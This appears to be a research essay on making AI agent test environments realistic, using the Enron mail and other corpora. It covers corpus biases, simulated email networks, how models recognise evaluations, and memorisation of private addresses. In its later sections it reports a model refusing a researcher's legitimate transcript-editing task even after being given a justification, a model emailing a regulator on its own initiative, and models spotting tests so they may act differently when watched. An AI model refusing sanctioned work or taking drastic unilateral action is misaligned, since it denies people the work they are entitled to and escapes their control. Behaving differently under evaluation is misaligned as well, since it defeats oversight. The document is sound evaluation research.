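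How the researcher splits the corpus also affects the floor. Splitting by message puts mail from the same people about the same deals in both halves, so the floor will be very low. If the split is by custodian, the halves contain different people, and a single heavy writer can shift one half's average. The custodian split is usually fairer, since a generated company consists of different people from the real one. Splitting Enron's mail by month would also raise the floor, because the company's final months were unlike the earlier ones.

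A poor baseline is useful for marking the other end of the scale from the noise floor. Miao and colleagues rewired a network so that everyone kept the same number of links but not the same correspondents. A simulation that scores no better than this network has not reproduced who writes to whom. If a researcher reports both the noise floor and the score of a random baseline, readers can see how much of the distance between them the generated records have covered.

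### Why a mailbox of 65 messages proves little

The 65-message mailbox that Singh and colleagues built for EmailBench is too small to give an agent much to search or to show a distribution's rare and extreme values.

If 1% of real messages are very long, a random sample of 65 would contain none of them about half the time (0.99⁶⁵ ≈ 0.52), so a designer can't conclude that anything is wrong with a generated mailbox of 65 that has none. Finding none is consistent with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 4.5%. Long threads are even rarer. About 0.3% of the Yahoo threads had 50 or more messages, and one thread that long would take up most of EmailBench.

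Averages from small samples are also uncertain when the distribution has a heavy tail. The standard deviation of the Yahoo reply lengths is 419 words, so the mean of 65 replies would have a standard error of 52 words, about a third of the mean itself. For reply times the standard deviation is 19,730 minutes, so the mean of 65 replies would have a standard error of 41 hours, more than twice the actual mean of 19 hours. Reducing that error to a tenth of the mean would take about 29,000 replies. Medians and shares are much more stable in small samples.

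A classifier fares no better. Take 65 generated messages and 65 real ones, and set half of them aside for the test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the chance of detecting a true difference:

power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²) )

Here ε is how far the program's true accuracy exceeds 1/2, n is the number of test messages, z is 1.645 for a 5% error rate, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a true accuracy of 0.60 and 65 test messages, the power is about 49%, so the test would miss that difference about half the time.

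A small mailbox therefore passes these tests more easily than a large one, whatever its quality. One solution is to run the pipeline many times and test the pooled output, which judges the generator instead of a single mailbox. This doesn't work for EmailBench, whose program always produces the same 65 messages. A pipeline that uses a language model can produce hundreds of different mailboxes, though each run costs money.

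### An email network simulated by language models

Miao and colleagues applied 15 measures to simulated versions of the Enron and Internet Engineering Task Force networks. GPT-5 wrote a professional profile of each person from their past messages, and a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then played that person. Each time the simulation woke an agent, the agent read its history and new mail and chose whether to reply, start a conversation or do nothing. The researchers simulated four separate eight-day periods in each corpus and averaged the results. The Enron agents had 32 days of history and the Task Force agents had 60.

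The measures fall into four groups. The first covers daily and weekly rhythms, including burstiness. The second covers short sequences of messages. For example, two messages within eight hours can form six patterns, such as A writing to B and B answering, or A writing to B and then to C. Miao and colleagues compare the frequencies of these patterns using Jensen–Shannon divergence. The third group describes the shape of the whole network, and the fourth describes the position of individuals in it, such as whether the ten best-connected people are the same in the simulation as in reality.

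In their first experiments, Miao and colleagues woke all the agents every three hours. Even when the agents had full profiles and 32 days of history, the Jensen–Shannon divergence for two-message patterns within eight hours was 0.34, compared with 0.38 for the rewired network. Letting 10% of the accounts replay real messages kept the traffic from collapsing, but the other agents then wrote too much. The researchers suspect that training models to be helpful makes them answer too readily.

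They next compared four ways of deciding when each agent checks its mail. The table gives some of the errors for Enron.

| When agents wake | Daily rhythm | Weekend-to-weekday ratio | Three-message patterns within 24 hours | Two-way links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at fixed intervals | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| When the language model chooses | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| At hours drawn from the person's own past mail | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
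| When a Hawkes process decides | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The Hawkes process is the timing model in which each message briefly raises the chance of another. The rate at which a person wakes at time t is

λ(t) = μ(t) + Σ αβ e^(−β(t − tₖ))

Here μ(t) is a base rate for each of the 168 hours of the week, and the sum runs over the person's earlier messages, sent at times tₖ. Each message raises the rate by αβ, and the increase then fades at a speed set by β. The researchers set β from the typical gap between messages and fitted the other values to the 32 days before the simulation began. This method ranked first on all four measures in the table, though it tied with another on three-message patterns. It also cut the average cost of the Enron simulations from $13 to $1.40, mainly because the agents woke less often.

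The third row shows that matching one quantity can leave another wrong. Drawing times from each person's past hours improved the daily rhythm, but the weekend error of 0.98 was the worst of the four. The simulated staff wrote about as much on a Saturday as on a Tuesday because the method used the hours people worked but not the days.

Miao and colleagues then compared their full system with other ways of simulating a network, including a Hawkes process on its own, which generates who writes to whom and when but no text. On Enron, the Hawkes process scored better than the language-model agents on daily rhythm (0.08 against 0.15, where lower is better), weekends (0.02 against 0.05) and two-way links (0.09 against 0.11). The agents did better on three-message patterns (0.27 against 0.33) and on identifying the people who connect different parts of the network. The researchers also ranked the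 methods within each of the four groups of measures. The average ranks were almost level on Enron, at 1.8 for the Hawkes process and 1.9 for the agents, but the Hawkes process was ahead on the Task Force network, at 1.8 against 2.3.

Miao and colleagues describe their system as the most balanced, which is fair, since the Hawkes process did poorly on short sequences. But a method that writes no words did as well or better overall, so most of these measures, which describe message traffic and not what people say, can't show whether an agent would find the messages believable.

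The study tests the text separately by comparing each agent's emails with the real messages of everyone in the network to see whose writing they most resemble. On Enron, a model that compares meaning ranked the right person first 34% of the time and in the top five 68% of the time. With 149 candidates, chance would give 0.7% and 3%. The agents clearly picked up something of each person's style or subjects. However, each agent could see that person's earlier emails, and reusing names and projects from them would also raise the score. The researchers don't report how often a person's new real emails are matched to that person, so it is unclear whether 34% is close to the best possible result.

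None of the baselines was another week of real mail, so readers can't tell whether an error of 0.11 for two-way links is a remaining fault in the simulation or the normal difference between one week at Enron and the next.

### What a good match can hide

A generated mailbox can lie within the noise floor on all nine quantities and still be unrealistic. Suppose someone takes Enron's real mail and swaps the texts of emails of similar length written by the same person, leaving the senders, recipients and times as they were. Message lengths, vocabulary, reply times and the network of contacts stay practically the same, and so do the distances from the original corpus. But a question about a gas contract may now get an answer about a child's football match, and an agent reading the mail would notice such mismatches within a few messages.

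Comparing one quantity at a time (its marginal distribution) can't detect incoherence between messages. Measures that link messages together can detect some of it. In the Yahoo data, replies became faster as a thread went on, except for the last one, which was much slower and shorter. Reply time also increased with reply length, up to about 200 words. A designer can check generated threads for both patterns. Checking that an answer fits its question requires a person or a language model to read the thread. The swapped corpus is a useful control, because a measure that gives it the same score as the original is not sensitive to coherence.

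Designers can also tune a generator to the measures, deliberately or not. A designer who learned that a third of real mail is unread could mark every third message as unread, as EmailBench does, and match the share with a pattern that no real inbox has. Designers usually guard against this by dividing the quantities into two sets, adjusting the generator using one, and checking the other only once, at the end. If the mailbox matches real mail on the tuned quantities, such as length and reply time, but not on the held-out ones, such as weekend mail and duplicates, the designer has fitted the measures without capturing the behaviour that produces them.

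A generated mailbox that matches Enron's on the held-back quantities has still been compared with only one company. The Enron corpus contains hundreds of thousands of messages, but for questions about companies it is a sample of one. Splitting it in half shows how much Enron's staff differ from one another, but not how much Enron differs from a hospital or a software firm. As an extreme contrast, Di Cursi and colleagues studied an archive centred on a single public figure, which became public through a legal investigation. Its owner sent about 22 messages a day, more than twenty times the Enron average. Standard methods for sorting contacts into circles failed on that archive until the researchers rescaled them.

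A designer can address this by calculating a second noise floor between real organisations. With access to Avocado, they could measure its distance from Enron on each quantity to estimate how far apart two real companies can be. If Avocado's message lengths were 0.25 from Enron's, a generated company 0.20 from Enron would be well within the range of real ones, even if two halves of Enron differed by only 0.02. A generated company at 0.02 would copy Enron very closely, which most tests don't need and which may be less useful than a distinct company. Two companies give only one distance, so the designer would want several more companies before calling any value normal.

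## How do age, sector and selection limit these corpora?

A generated mailbox that matches Enron's statistics also copies whatever was unusual about Enron. The mail is more than twenty years old, comes mostly from managers at one American energy company, and became public because regulators investigated it. These facts distort different measurements, and a designer can correct only some of the distortions.

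### Age

Enron's staff wrote their email before smartphones, workplace chat such as Slack, shared online documents and AI assistants became common. Without email on their phones, most people could answer only at a desk. A designer who copies Enron's quiet evenings and weekends will probably make a simulated modern office too quiet after hours.

Di Cursi and colleagues compared Enron with one person's archive from 2009 to 2018 and found a very different daily rhythm. The owner was least active during working hours and busiest between 7 and 8 p.m. They attribute this to the personal nature of the correspondence, so the difference may not be due to the archive's age, and the archive can't show how office hours have changed.

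Age also affects the length and number of messages. In 2001, people often emailed colleagues quick questions that they might send by chat today. If a designer matches a generated company's email to Enron's and also gives the company chat channels, its inboxes will probably contain too many short messages.

The way staff share files has also changed. *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues), which describes an exercise in searching company records for use in lawsuits, reports 455,449 distinct Enron messages with 230,143 attachments, or about one attachment for every two messages. *Learning with Weak Supervision for Email Intent Detection* (Shu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) reports 938,035 emails with 325,506 attachments in Avocado, or about one for every three. Staff who share documents online would send links instead, so neither ratio is a safe target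 for a new environment.

The Enron mail also can't show how people phrase instructions to an AI agent, how much they delegate, or how colleagues react when an agent answers on someone's behalf.

### Sector, role and language

About one in ten documents in Cormack and colleagues' collection concerns energy schedules and bids. This affects any measure of vocabulary and the types of message that seem normal. The message types Singh and colleagues took from Enron for EmailBench include regulatory alerts. These suit a company that trades electricity under federal supervision, but a design studio would receive few.

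*Searching Personal Collections* (2024) describes all 158 custodians as managers and executives, but Cohen's distribution notice, which is closer to the source, says only that most were senior managers. The difference matters because a researcher can give more weight to junior employees' records only if the corpus includes some.

Senior staff probably differ from others in how long their messages are, how many people they write to, and how often they make requests instead of carrying them out. Junior staff are only partly visible. Di Cursi and colleagues found 35,848 addresses in the corpus, but only 158 users had complete mailboxes. An email between two clerks appears only if someone sent a copy to a custodian. Baselines for messages per person, or for the share of links that run in both directions, therefore describe the custodians and their contacts, not the whole company.

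The Enron mail is also overwhelmingly English. In *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues report that reviewers left about 4% of 49,285 Enron documents unjudged because the documents were in another language, missing, illegible or longer than 300 pages. Other languages therefore made up at most about 4% of the sample, though it favoured documents that search teams had picked out as relevant. A test environment that simulates an office where colleagues switch between languages needs another reference.

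### A detector that failed outside Enron

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* measures how far performance can drop when a tool trained on Enron email is applied to different email. The researchers trained a spam classifier on 33,218 labelled messages from a collection based on the Enron corpus, then tested it on 2,000 emails from an invented facilities department that deals with matters such as vendor access and firmware updates. Of these, 300 were phishing or otherwise suspicious, and another 300 were legitimate messages that used similar language, such as an approved request for remote access.

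The table gives precision, the share of flagged messages that were truly suspicious, and recall, the share of suspicious messages that the program flagged. F1 combines the two into a score from 0 to 1.

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron mail, on messages held out from training | 0.746 | 0.917 | 0.805 |
| Facilities mail, with the threshold chosen on Enron | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
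| Facilities mail, with a new threshold | 0.152 | 0.953 | 0.261 |
| Facilities mail, after further training on it | 0.949 | 1.000 | 0.974 |

With the Enron threshold, the program flagged none of the facilities messages. With a reset threshold, it flagged 94% of them and scored 0.261, the same score as flagging every message. No threshold would have fixed this, because the program ranked the messages poorly. Its average precision over all thresholds was 0.128, while a random ranking would score about 0.15, because 15% of the messages were suspicious.

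The fall in F1 from 0.805 to zero exaggerates the difference between the two workplaces. F1 depends on how common the suspicious messages are, and flagging every message would score 0.68 in a collection that is 51% spam, like the full Enron spam set. The program was weak even on Enron, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. It had also learned to spot spam, while many of the suspicious facilities emails imitated ordinary work requests.

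Because the facilities emails were generated from templates, some of the drop may reflect the difference between human and template writing rather than the difference between energy trading and building maintenance. The templates may also have made the recovery to 0.974 easier, although the researchers tested the program on template families it had not seen in training. They present the recovery as evidence that adaptation is feasible and call for tests on real organisational mail.

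The experiment shows the risk designers take when they use Enron's norms to define what is unusual in another workplace. The same framework includes a style check based on Enron's average sentence length of 14.6 words, which could mark ordinary staff as suspicious in a department that writes terse work orders.

### What the investigators collected, and what is missing

Enron handed over the emails in response to FERC's requests during an inquiry into energy prices, so the roughly 150 mailboxes were not chosen to represent the company's thousands of employees. Departments with little bearing on the inquiry may be nearly absent, and one or two mailboxes can't provide reliable figures for, say, a human resources team.

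Later deletions removed sensitive messages from the corpus. *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026) describes several rounds of removals at employees' request before the 2015 version. People ask for the removal of private or embarrassing messages, so estimates based on the corpus of how much sensitive material an agent would meet in a mailbox will be too low.

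FERC also released some emails later, when its reasons for withholding them expired, according to Hedin and colleagues. So two researchers who obtained the mail at different times may have different amounts of sensitive material, even if they processed it the same way.

Some information was never put in an email. Sutradhar and colleagues point out that unanswered emails and abandoned threads are meaningful in a real company because they mark options that people did not pursue. But in a corpus, an ignored email looks the same as one answered in person. The share of emails without a written reply therefore overstates how many were ignored. Measured reply times also leave out answers given by phone, which may have been the quickest.

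People who are doing something wrong have an extra reason to avoid writing it down. Eavescasting, or writing with a future lawsuit in mind, also discourages people from discussing misconduct plainly. The mail may therefore plainly discuss only some of the misconduct that occurred.

### How much Enron mail concerns the fraud?

Companies rarely publish their internal mail by choice, and most of the company records described so far became available after the company closed, was sued or was hacked. Archives that data companies buy from closed businesses are newer, but they also leave out firms that are doing well. Baselines built from these sources may therefore contain too much crisis and wrongdoing.

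Two years of the legal search exercise allow a rough count of relevant documents in the Enron collection. Lawyers wrote a mock complaint accusing a company of securities fraud, and requests for documents on seven subjects. For the 2010 exercise, volunteers with legal training judged a sample of 2,720 documents for each subject. Three people judged each document, and the majority decided. Cormack and colleagues estimated from these judgements how many of the collection's 685,592 documents were relevant.

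| Subject | Estimated documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Energy schedules and bids | 67,938 | 9.9% |
| Fantasy football and betting on football | 20,929 | 3.1% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 6,362 | 0.9% |
| Deals said to comply with an accounting standard, FAS 140 | 6,312 | 0.9% |
| Whether the company would meet its forecasts | 3,125 | 0.5% |
| "Prepay" commodity deals | 1,886 | 0.3% |
| Contacts with financial analysts | 866 | 0.1% |

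The last five subjects are the closest to the alleged fraud. Together they account for at most 2.7% of the documents, less than football alone. The estimates are imprecise, and the one for destroying or keeping documents ranges from 2,786 to 9,937. But the upper limits of all five add up to only 3.9% of the documents.

Most of those documents are probably innocent. A memo about how long to keep records counts as relevant to the third subject, and a routine accounting note counts as relevant to the fourth. But the five subjects don't cover everything Enron did wrong, and some of the documents about energy bids may concern the price manipulation that FERC was investigating. The 2.7% figure is a rough guide to how much people at Enron wrote about troubled matters, and the share that would incriminate anyone must be much smaller.

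Designers can make large errors if they take this share from a labelled dataset instead. *Sensitive Information Detection* (2020) uses sentences labelled for four of the same subjects. Between 13% and 59% of the sentences in each set are positive, roughly 25 to 70 times the shares in the table. The comparison is inexact because the table gives shares of whole documents, not sentences. Still, datasets for training a classifier usually contain far more positive examples than a mailbox would, so they can't supply a base rate.

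The crisis affected who wrote to whom more than these counts suggest. Ben Collingsworth and Ronaldo Menezes studied email traffic around key events in Enron's last 18 months, such as Jeffrey Skilling's resignation, without reading the messages. The groups of people who all wrote to one another changed most about a month before the events, according to Discover's *Enron E-mails May Reveal Pre-Crisis Patterns at Large Companies*. A researcher who wants a baseline for an ordinary month therefore can't just remove the weeks of public scandal. An earlier period is safer but has fewer active mailboxes. Di Cursi and colleagues count 127 active mailbox owners in 2000 and 156 in 2001.

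### Correcting for a skewed corpus

A designer who knows how a corpus differs from the intended workforce can correct some figures by post-stratification. This method sorts the real messages into groups, calculates the average for each group, and combines the averages using the groups' shares in the target workforce:

estimate = Σ W_g × ȳ_g

Here W_g is group g's share of messages in the target workforce and ȳ_g is the group's average in the corpus.

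Suppose executives average 60 words per message and other staff average 120 (invented figures). In a corpus where executives wrote 70% of the messages, the average is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 120 = 78 words. In a workforce where executives write 10% of the messages, it is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 120 = 114 words. A generated company tuned to the raw corpus would have messages about a third too short for that workforce.

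Weighting each executive message by 0.10/0.70 ≈ 0.14 and each of the others by 0.90/0.30 = 3 gives the same result. The designer can use these weights to correct the whole distribution of message lengths or sending times, as well as an average.

The shares must refer to messages, not people. If executives are 10% of the staff but each writes three times as many messages as anyone else, they write 25% of the messages, and the correct average length is 105 words.

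Weighting makes the estimate less precise because the estimate then relies heavily on messages from the group that the corpus under-represents. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each message. In the example, the 1,000 weighted messages give about the same precision as 368 unweighted ones. If only a few people wrote the 300 non-executive messages, the effective sample size is even smaller, because one person's messages resemble each other.

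Correcting for several skews at once soon leaves too few messages in each group. *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection* describes a subset of 1,702 Enron emails, hand-labelled with 53 categories. If each email belonged to only one category, there would be an average of about 32 per category. Dividing these between executives and other staff would leave some groups almost empty.

Weighting also can't make up for a kind of record that the corpus lacks. Suppose 40% of the target company's messages are chat messages, but the corpus contains only email. The required weight for chat would be 0.40/0, which is undefined. If email averages 114 words, the average message length is 68.4 + 0.4c, where c is the average length of a chat message, and the corpus has no data on c. Guessing 5 words for c gives an average of about 70, while guessing 40 gives about 84. Similarly, no weight can restore the emails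 that junior Enron staff sent only to each other, because they are missing from the corpus.

Post-stratification also assumes that people in the same group behave alike in the corpus and in the target population. If non-executive staff now write 50 words per message instead of 120, the weighted estimate of 114 is wrong, and nothing in the corpus would reveal the error.

### What may hold across companies and decades

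Old corpora could still be useful if some habits change little, but there are few collections to check this with. *Searching Personal Collections* lists three test collections of email: Enron, Avocado, and 198,394 messages from the mailing lists of the World Wide Web Consortium, a web standards body.

Email conversations may have stayed a similar length over time. Threads in the Yahoo Mail study, published more than a decade after Enron's collapse, were about as long as Enron's. The match may be partly luck, because the studies used different rules to build threads and covered different kinds of mail. Still, it would be surprising if most email conversations today were long.

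The way people divide their attention among contacts may also be similar in older and newer archives. Di Cursi and colleagues found circles of contacts like those at Enron in the later single-person archive, but only after multiplying the expected contact frequencies by 17. They set that factor using the owner's five closest contacts, so the innermost circle is almost guaranteed to fit and only the outer circles test the idea. The Enron result is also selective because it comes from only the 30 owners, out of 156 active that year, whose contacts fell into five circles.

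The frequencies themselves differed, with Enron's staff writing to their closest contacts about 35 times a year and the owner of the other archive writing to theirs nearly 2,000 times. A designer can more safely copy the pattern of a few close contacts and many distant ones than Enron's message counts.

Some simple requests also look alike in different companies. Shu and colleagues trained software to recognise emails that propose a meeting. A model trained on Avocado's mail classified 73.8% of Enron's messages correctly, where guessing would score 50%. A model trained only on Enron's labelled mail scored 71.7%, and one trained on both scored 82.1%. Avocado offered many more training examples, which may explain its small lead. The gain from combining the two may mean that each company's mail contained something useful that the other lacked, or only that more data helped.

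In another test across the two companies, *Entities of Interest* (2021) describes a model that predicts who will receive an email. Its settings came from Enron, yet it did better on Avocado for every group of users. Avocado has more mail per person and fewer possible recipients, which makes the prediction easier. The settings evidently worked in a second company, but the score depended on the size and shape of the corpus. A generated company may therefore match Enron's score on such a test because it has a similar number of contacts and messages, even if its staff choose whom to write to quite differently.

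## Does real material make a test harder for a model to recognise?

A model may recognise a test because the setting looks artificial, for example when every colleague writes in the same tidy style, or because its training data included the same emails or code. Real records should make a setting look less artificial, but a model is most likely to have seen the best-known collections in training. A mailbox like EmailBench's, which keeps the real names of Enron staff, is fully exposed to that risk.

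Researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately. Experiments on artificial settings use coding sessions and chats, while those on familiar sources rely heavily on Enron's email.

### Re-creating real coding sessions

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models would sabotage safety research inside a simulated AI company. They used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one language model simulates the user and the results of the tested model's actions. By default, the simulating model sometimes produced suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. So the researchers studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to Anthropic's servers, and built a test scaffold with similar tools and instructions.

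The UK AI Security Institute checked the scaffold using logs of its own staff's Claude Code sessions. A language model summarised each session as a task, and Petri's simulated user then gave that task to a model in the scaffold. Three Claude models each saw one real session and one simulated session and had to say which was more likely to be a test. Most of the models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, reached 62%.

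Both sides of this comparison used the same tasks, so it isolates the effect of the environment, meaning the tools, the user and the results of actions. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. When they ran their sabotage scenarios in the same scaffold, every model they asked rated those sessions as more test-like than the staff's real sessions. The models often reasoned that the situation was unusually sensitive, and more realistic detail would not change that.

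Suspicion caused by the task may do less damage, since the same request could also raise suspicion in real use. The researchers saw a small example of this in their own work when one of them asked Claude Code to edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use during a test. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher added a file explaining why the work mattered, and the pre-release Opus 4.5 refused even with the file.

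However, the institute's logs are an unusual sample. Its staff test AI systems for a living, so some of their real sessions may look like tests, which would make the simulated ones easier to mistake for real. The logs also served only as a source of tasks and a standard of comparison, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent works among real records.

### Better simulation without real records

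Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two other ways of making Petri's tests more convincing. In critique refinement, Petri's auditor drafts four versions of its next message or tool result. A second copy of the tested model criticises each draft, the auditor rewrites it, and the cycle runs twice. The copy then compares the drafts in pairs and picks the one that looks most like real use. The other, a harness called DISH, runs the tested model inside the software that customers use, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, while the auditor controls what comes back.

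The researchers measured both with a "realism win rate". They showed the tested model a simulated session beside a real one and counted how often it ranked the simulated one as more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would score 50%.

| Tested model | Win rate before and after critique refinement (about 149 scenarios) | Win rate before and after the harness (24 coding scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
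| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

Most of these gains are proportionally large, but the simulated sessions still lost most comparisons. The harness's gains are statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The real sessions in the main comparison were 20 conversations from WildChat, a public set of chats with ChatGPT, so a model could also identify the tests by their more dramatic subjects.

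To remove that difference, Ahlqvist and colleagues started simulations with the first user message of each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared every simulation with its original. Critique refinement raised the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model mistook the simulation for the real session, on all four models, and the harness raised it on three. With either technique alone, the win rate stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so these models picked the real session more than 80% of the time, compared with at most 62% in the institute's study.

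The newer models may be better at spotting simulations. The studies also used different logs and questions, and the comparison is stricter when a simulation shares its opening message with a real session than when it starts from a summary. A near-chance result for one generation of models does not reliably predict the result for the next.

More realistic tests also changed what the models did. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work, whereas it had refused in the ordinary tests, which made the harm obvious. GPT-5.5 behaved less alarmingly, because much of its worst behaviour had been drastic action, such as emailing a regulator, in scenarios where it couldn't reach a human. But making the tests more realistic also changed the scenarios in other ways. The score for how closely GPT-5.5's tests followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to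 1. The change in behaviour therefore can't be attributed to the models being less suspicious.

### Replaying real conversations

A tester can avoid most of the simulation by starting from real conversations. OpenAI announced in June 2026, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, that it had begun to do this before releasing models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the full account. The researchers take ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use, automatically remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply.

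When asked to classify its own sessions as real use or tests, GPT-5.2 called 5.12% of the replayed conversations tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real traffic. For conventional tests the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. GPT-5.2's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

The near-identical rates are not very surprising, because everything before the last reply is real. But because the method replays real conversations, it tests only situations that users have already created. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe a related method, LURE, that addresses this by replaying a real agent session and adding a test request at the end. An office test could do the same with a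 real thread, if the request fits what came before.

Replay is harder when an agent uses tools, because the tester must supply results for actions the original agent never took. Williams and colleagues studied this problem using about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. A language model simulated the tool results, and a judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the real beginning of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated. At first, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of cases. The figure rose to 49.5% when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only network services.

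That is the best evidence that real records can make an agent's surroundings hard to tell from real ones. It covers only one company's coding work and a single turn of each session, and it relied on access that outsiders lack. Outsiders can instead replay WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts of misbehaviour based on WildChat missed the later real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent traffic.

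### How well do models know the Enron mail?

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) notes that the Pile, a large public collection of training text, contains a processed copy of the Enron corpus. Any model trained on the Pile has therefore been trained on some of these emails. The developers of leading commercial models publish little about their training data, so researchers have to look for signs of the emails in the models' output.

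Early studies did this with models that are now very old. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) trained small models on the mail of individual Enron users and found that they had memorised three of the secrets in that mail. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022) asked for people's email addresses but left out Enron's own, because most follow the pattern firstname.lastname, which a model can guess. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT models and left them out for the same reason.

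Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, have newer results that account for models guessing email addresses. They kept only enron.com addresses that follow none of six common patterns, and drew 200 people at random from that set. They also invented 100 people with equally irregular addresses. A model could produce an invented person's address only by guessing, and none of the models ever produced one.

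The researchers asked for each address in several wordings, with up to ten attempts. They then trained the models to answer obscure factual questions, with no email addresses in the training material, and asked again.

| Model | Real addresses recalled, out of 200 | After the extra training | Real addresses listed when asked for any Enron staff | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
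| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 27 | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 | 74 | 50 | 83 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 could thus give the irregular work addresses of about one in six people in the sample. The largest of the three models recalled the most, but the models also differ in design and training data. The extra training can't have taught them the addresses, so it must have made memorised addresses easier to retrieve. A model that doesn't reproduce the Enron mail may still have memorised it.

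Recalling whole passages is rarer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) used 10,000 Enron passages to repeat an earlier test of Pythia 1B, a small model trained on the Pile. When the model always chose its most likely next word, it continued about 0.75% of the passages exactly. A measure that allows for repeated attempts gave 5% to 6%.

None of these studies shows that a model would recognise an unlabelled Enron email in an agent's inbox. Zhang and Mireshghallah's questions mention Enron, so the model doesn't have to make that connection itself. But a model needs to remember less to recognise a source than to recite it, so one that cannot produce Vince Kaminski's address may still know who he was.

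### Public code and published tests

Open-source projects raise the same problem, since their code, bug reports and fixes are on the public web. In SWE-bench, a widely used test, models have to fix real bugs from such projects. OpenAI audited a selected part of it in February 2026 and found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, as Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). A model that has been trained on a fix may reproduce it, which inflates its score. It may also recognise that the problem comes from SWE-bench.

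Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified all of about 3,000 SWE-bench sessions as tests. This doesn't show that it recognised the problems, because it could have identified the tests from their format alone.

Recognising a project matters less than recognising a test. Developers ask agents to work on VS Code or RisingWave every day, so familiar code from these projects doesn't suggest a test. A published bug from SWE-bench or the invented staff of TheAgentCompany is much stronger evidence of one. Designers can reduce the risk that a model recognises the test by using code changes made after its training data ends and inventing a new company around them.

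Enron's mail is closer to the published test than to the open-source project. Hardly anyone has an ordinary reason to give an AI agent control of an Enron executive's mailbox today. Historians and lawyers might ask an agent to search the mailbox, but they wouldn't ask it to answer the executive's email.

### Checking whether a model recognises the source

Before using a mailbox in a test, a researcher can check it in separate conversations, so that the questions don't alert the model. The check has three parts, each covering a different kind of knowledge.

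To check whether a model recognises the source, a researcher can show it a few dozen messages without the scenario's instructions and ask which organisation they come from. Asking the same question about invented messages provides a control. Mitchell and colleagues' prompt for emails from an unnamed American energy company around 2000 would produce suitable ones. If a model answered "Enron" for 45% of the real samples and 40% of the invented ones (figures made up for illustration), it would probably have recognised the industry and the period, not the emails themselves. Either kind of recognition could affect a test, but they need different remedies.

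A wrong answer or a refusal proves little. Before the extra training, Qwen3-8B refused about 86% of Zhang and Mireshghallah's questions about addresses. Asking for the company's name, which is not personal information, should produce fewer refusals.

A researcher can give the model the beginning of an email and compare its continuation with the real ending. Mitchell and colleagues did this with passages of 60 tokens (word pieces). They showed the model the first 50, asked for the last 10, and counted a success if the answer was within five changes of the original. Because some endings are easy to guess, they then subtracted the number of successes on passages the model had never seen. Their model had been trained on Enron mail for the experiment, so the unseen passages came from mail they had held back. A commercial model may have read the whole corpus, which would leave no unseen Enron mail.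 Invented emails are the nearest substitute, with standard disclaimers and signatures removed from both the real and invented sets.

One attempt per passage isn't enough to test whether a model has memorised it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby* in which Llama 1 13B's most likely continuation did not match the book exactly. But with ordinary sampling, the model would produce the exact text about one time in seven, and something very close to it at least 36% of the time.

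**The third part tests whether the names affect the model's behaviour**, while the first two show what it knows. The researcher runs the whole scenario in two versions, one with the real names and one with invented ones, and compares how often the model misbehaves and how often it remarks on being tested. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misbehaviour from 20% to 30%, at the usual 5% error rate, the researcher needs about 290 runs of each version.

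The check's result applies only to the model version tested. Extra training on unrelated facts more than doubled the number of addresses DeepSeek-V3.1 recalled, so researchers should repeat the check whenever the developer updates the model.

### What renaming leaves behind

Renaming removes the most obvious clue but leaves the wording of the emails. A model that has memorised a passage may still continue it correctly after two names change. Researchers can also check for recognition by giving the model the beginning of a renamed email. If the model writes the original name in its continuation, it has recognised the text.

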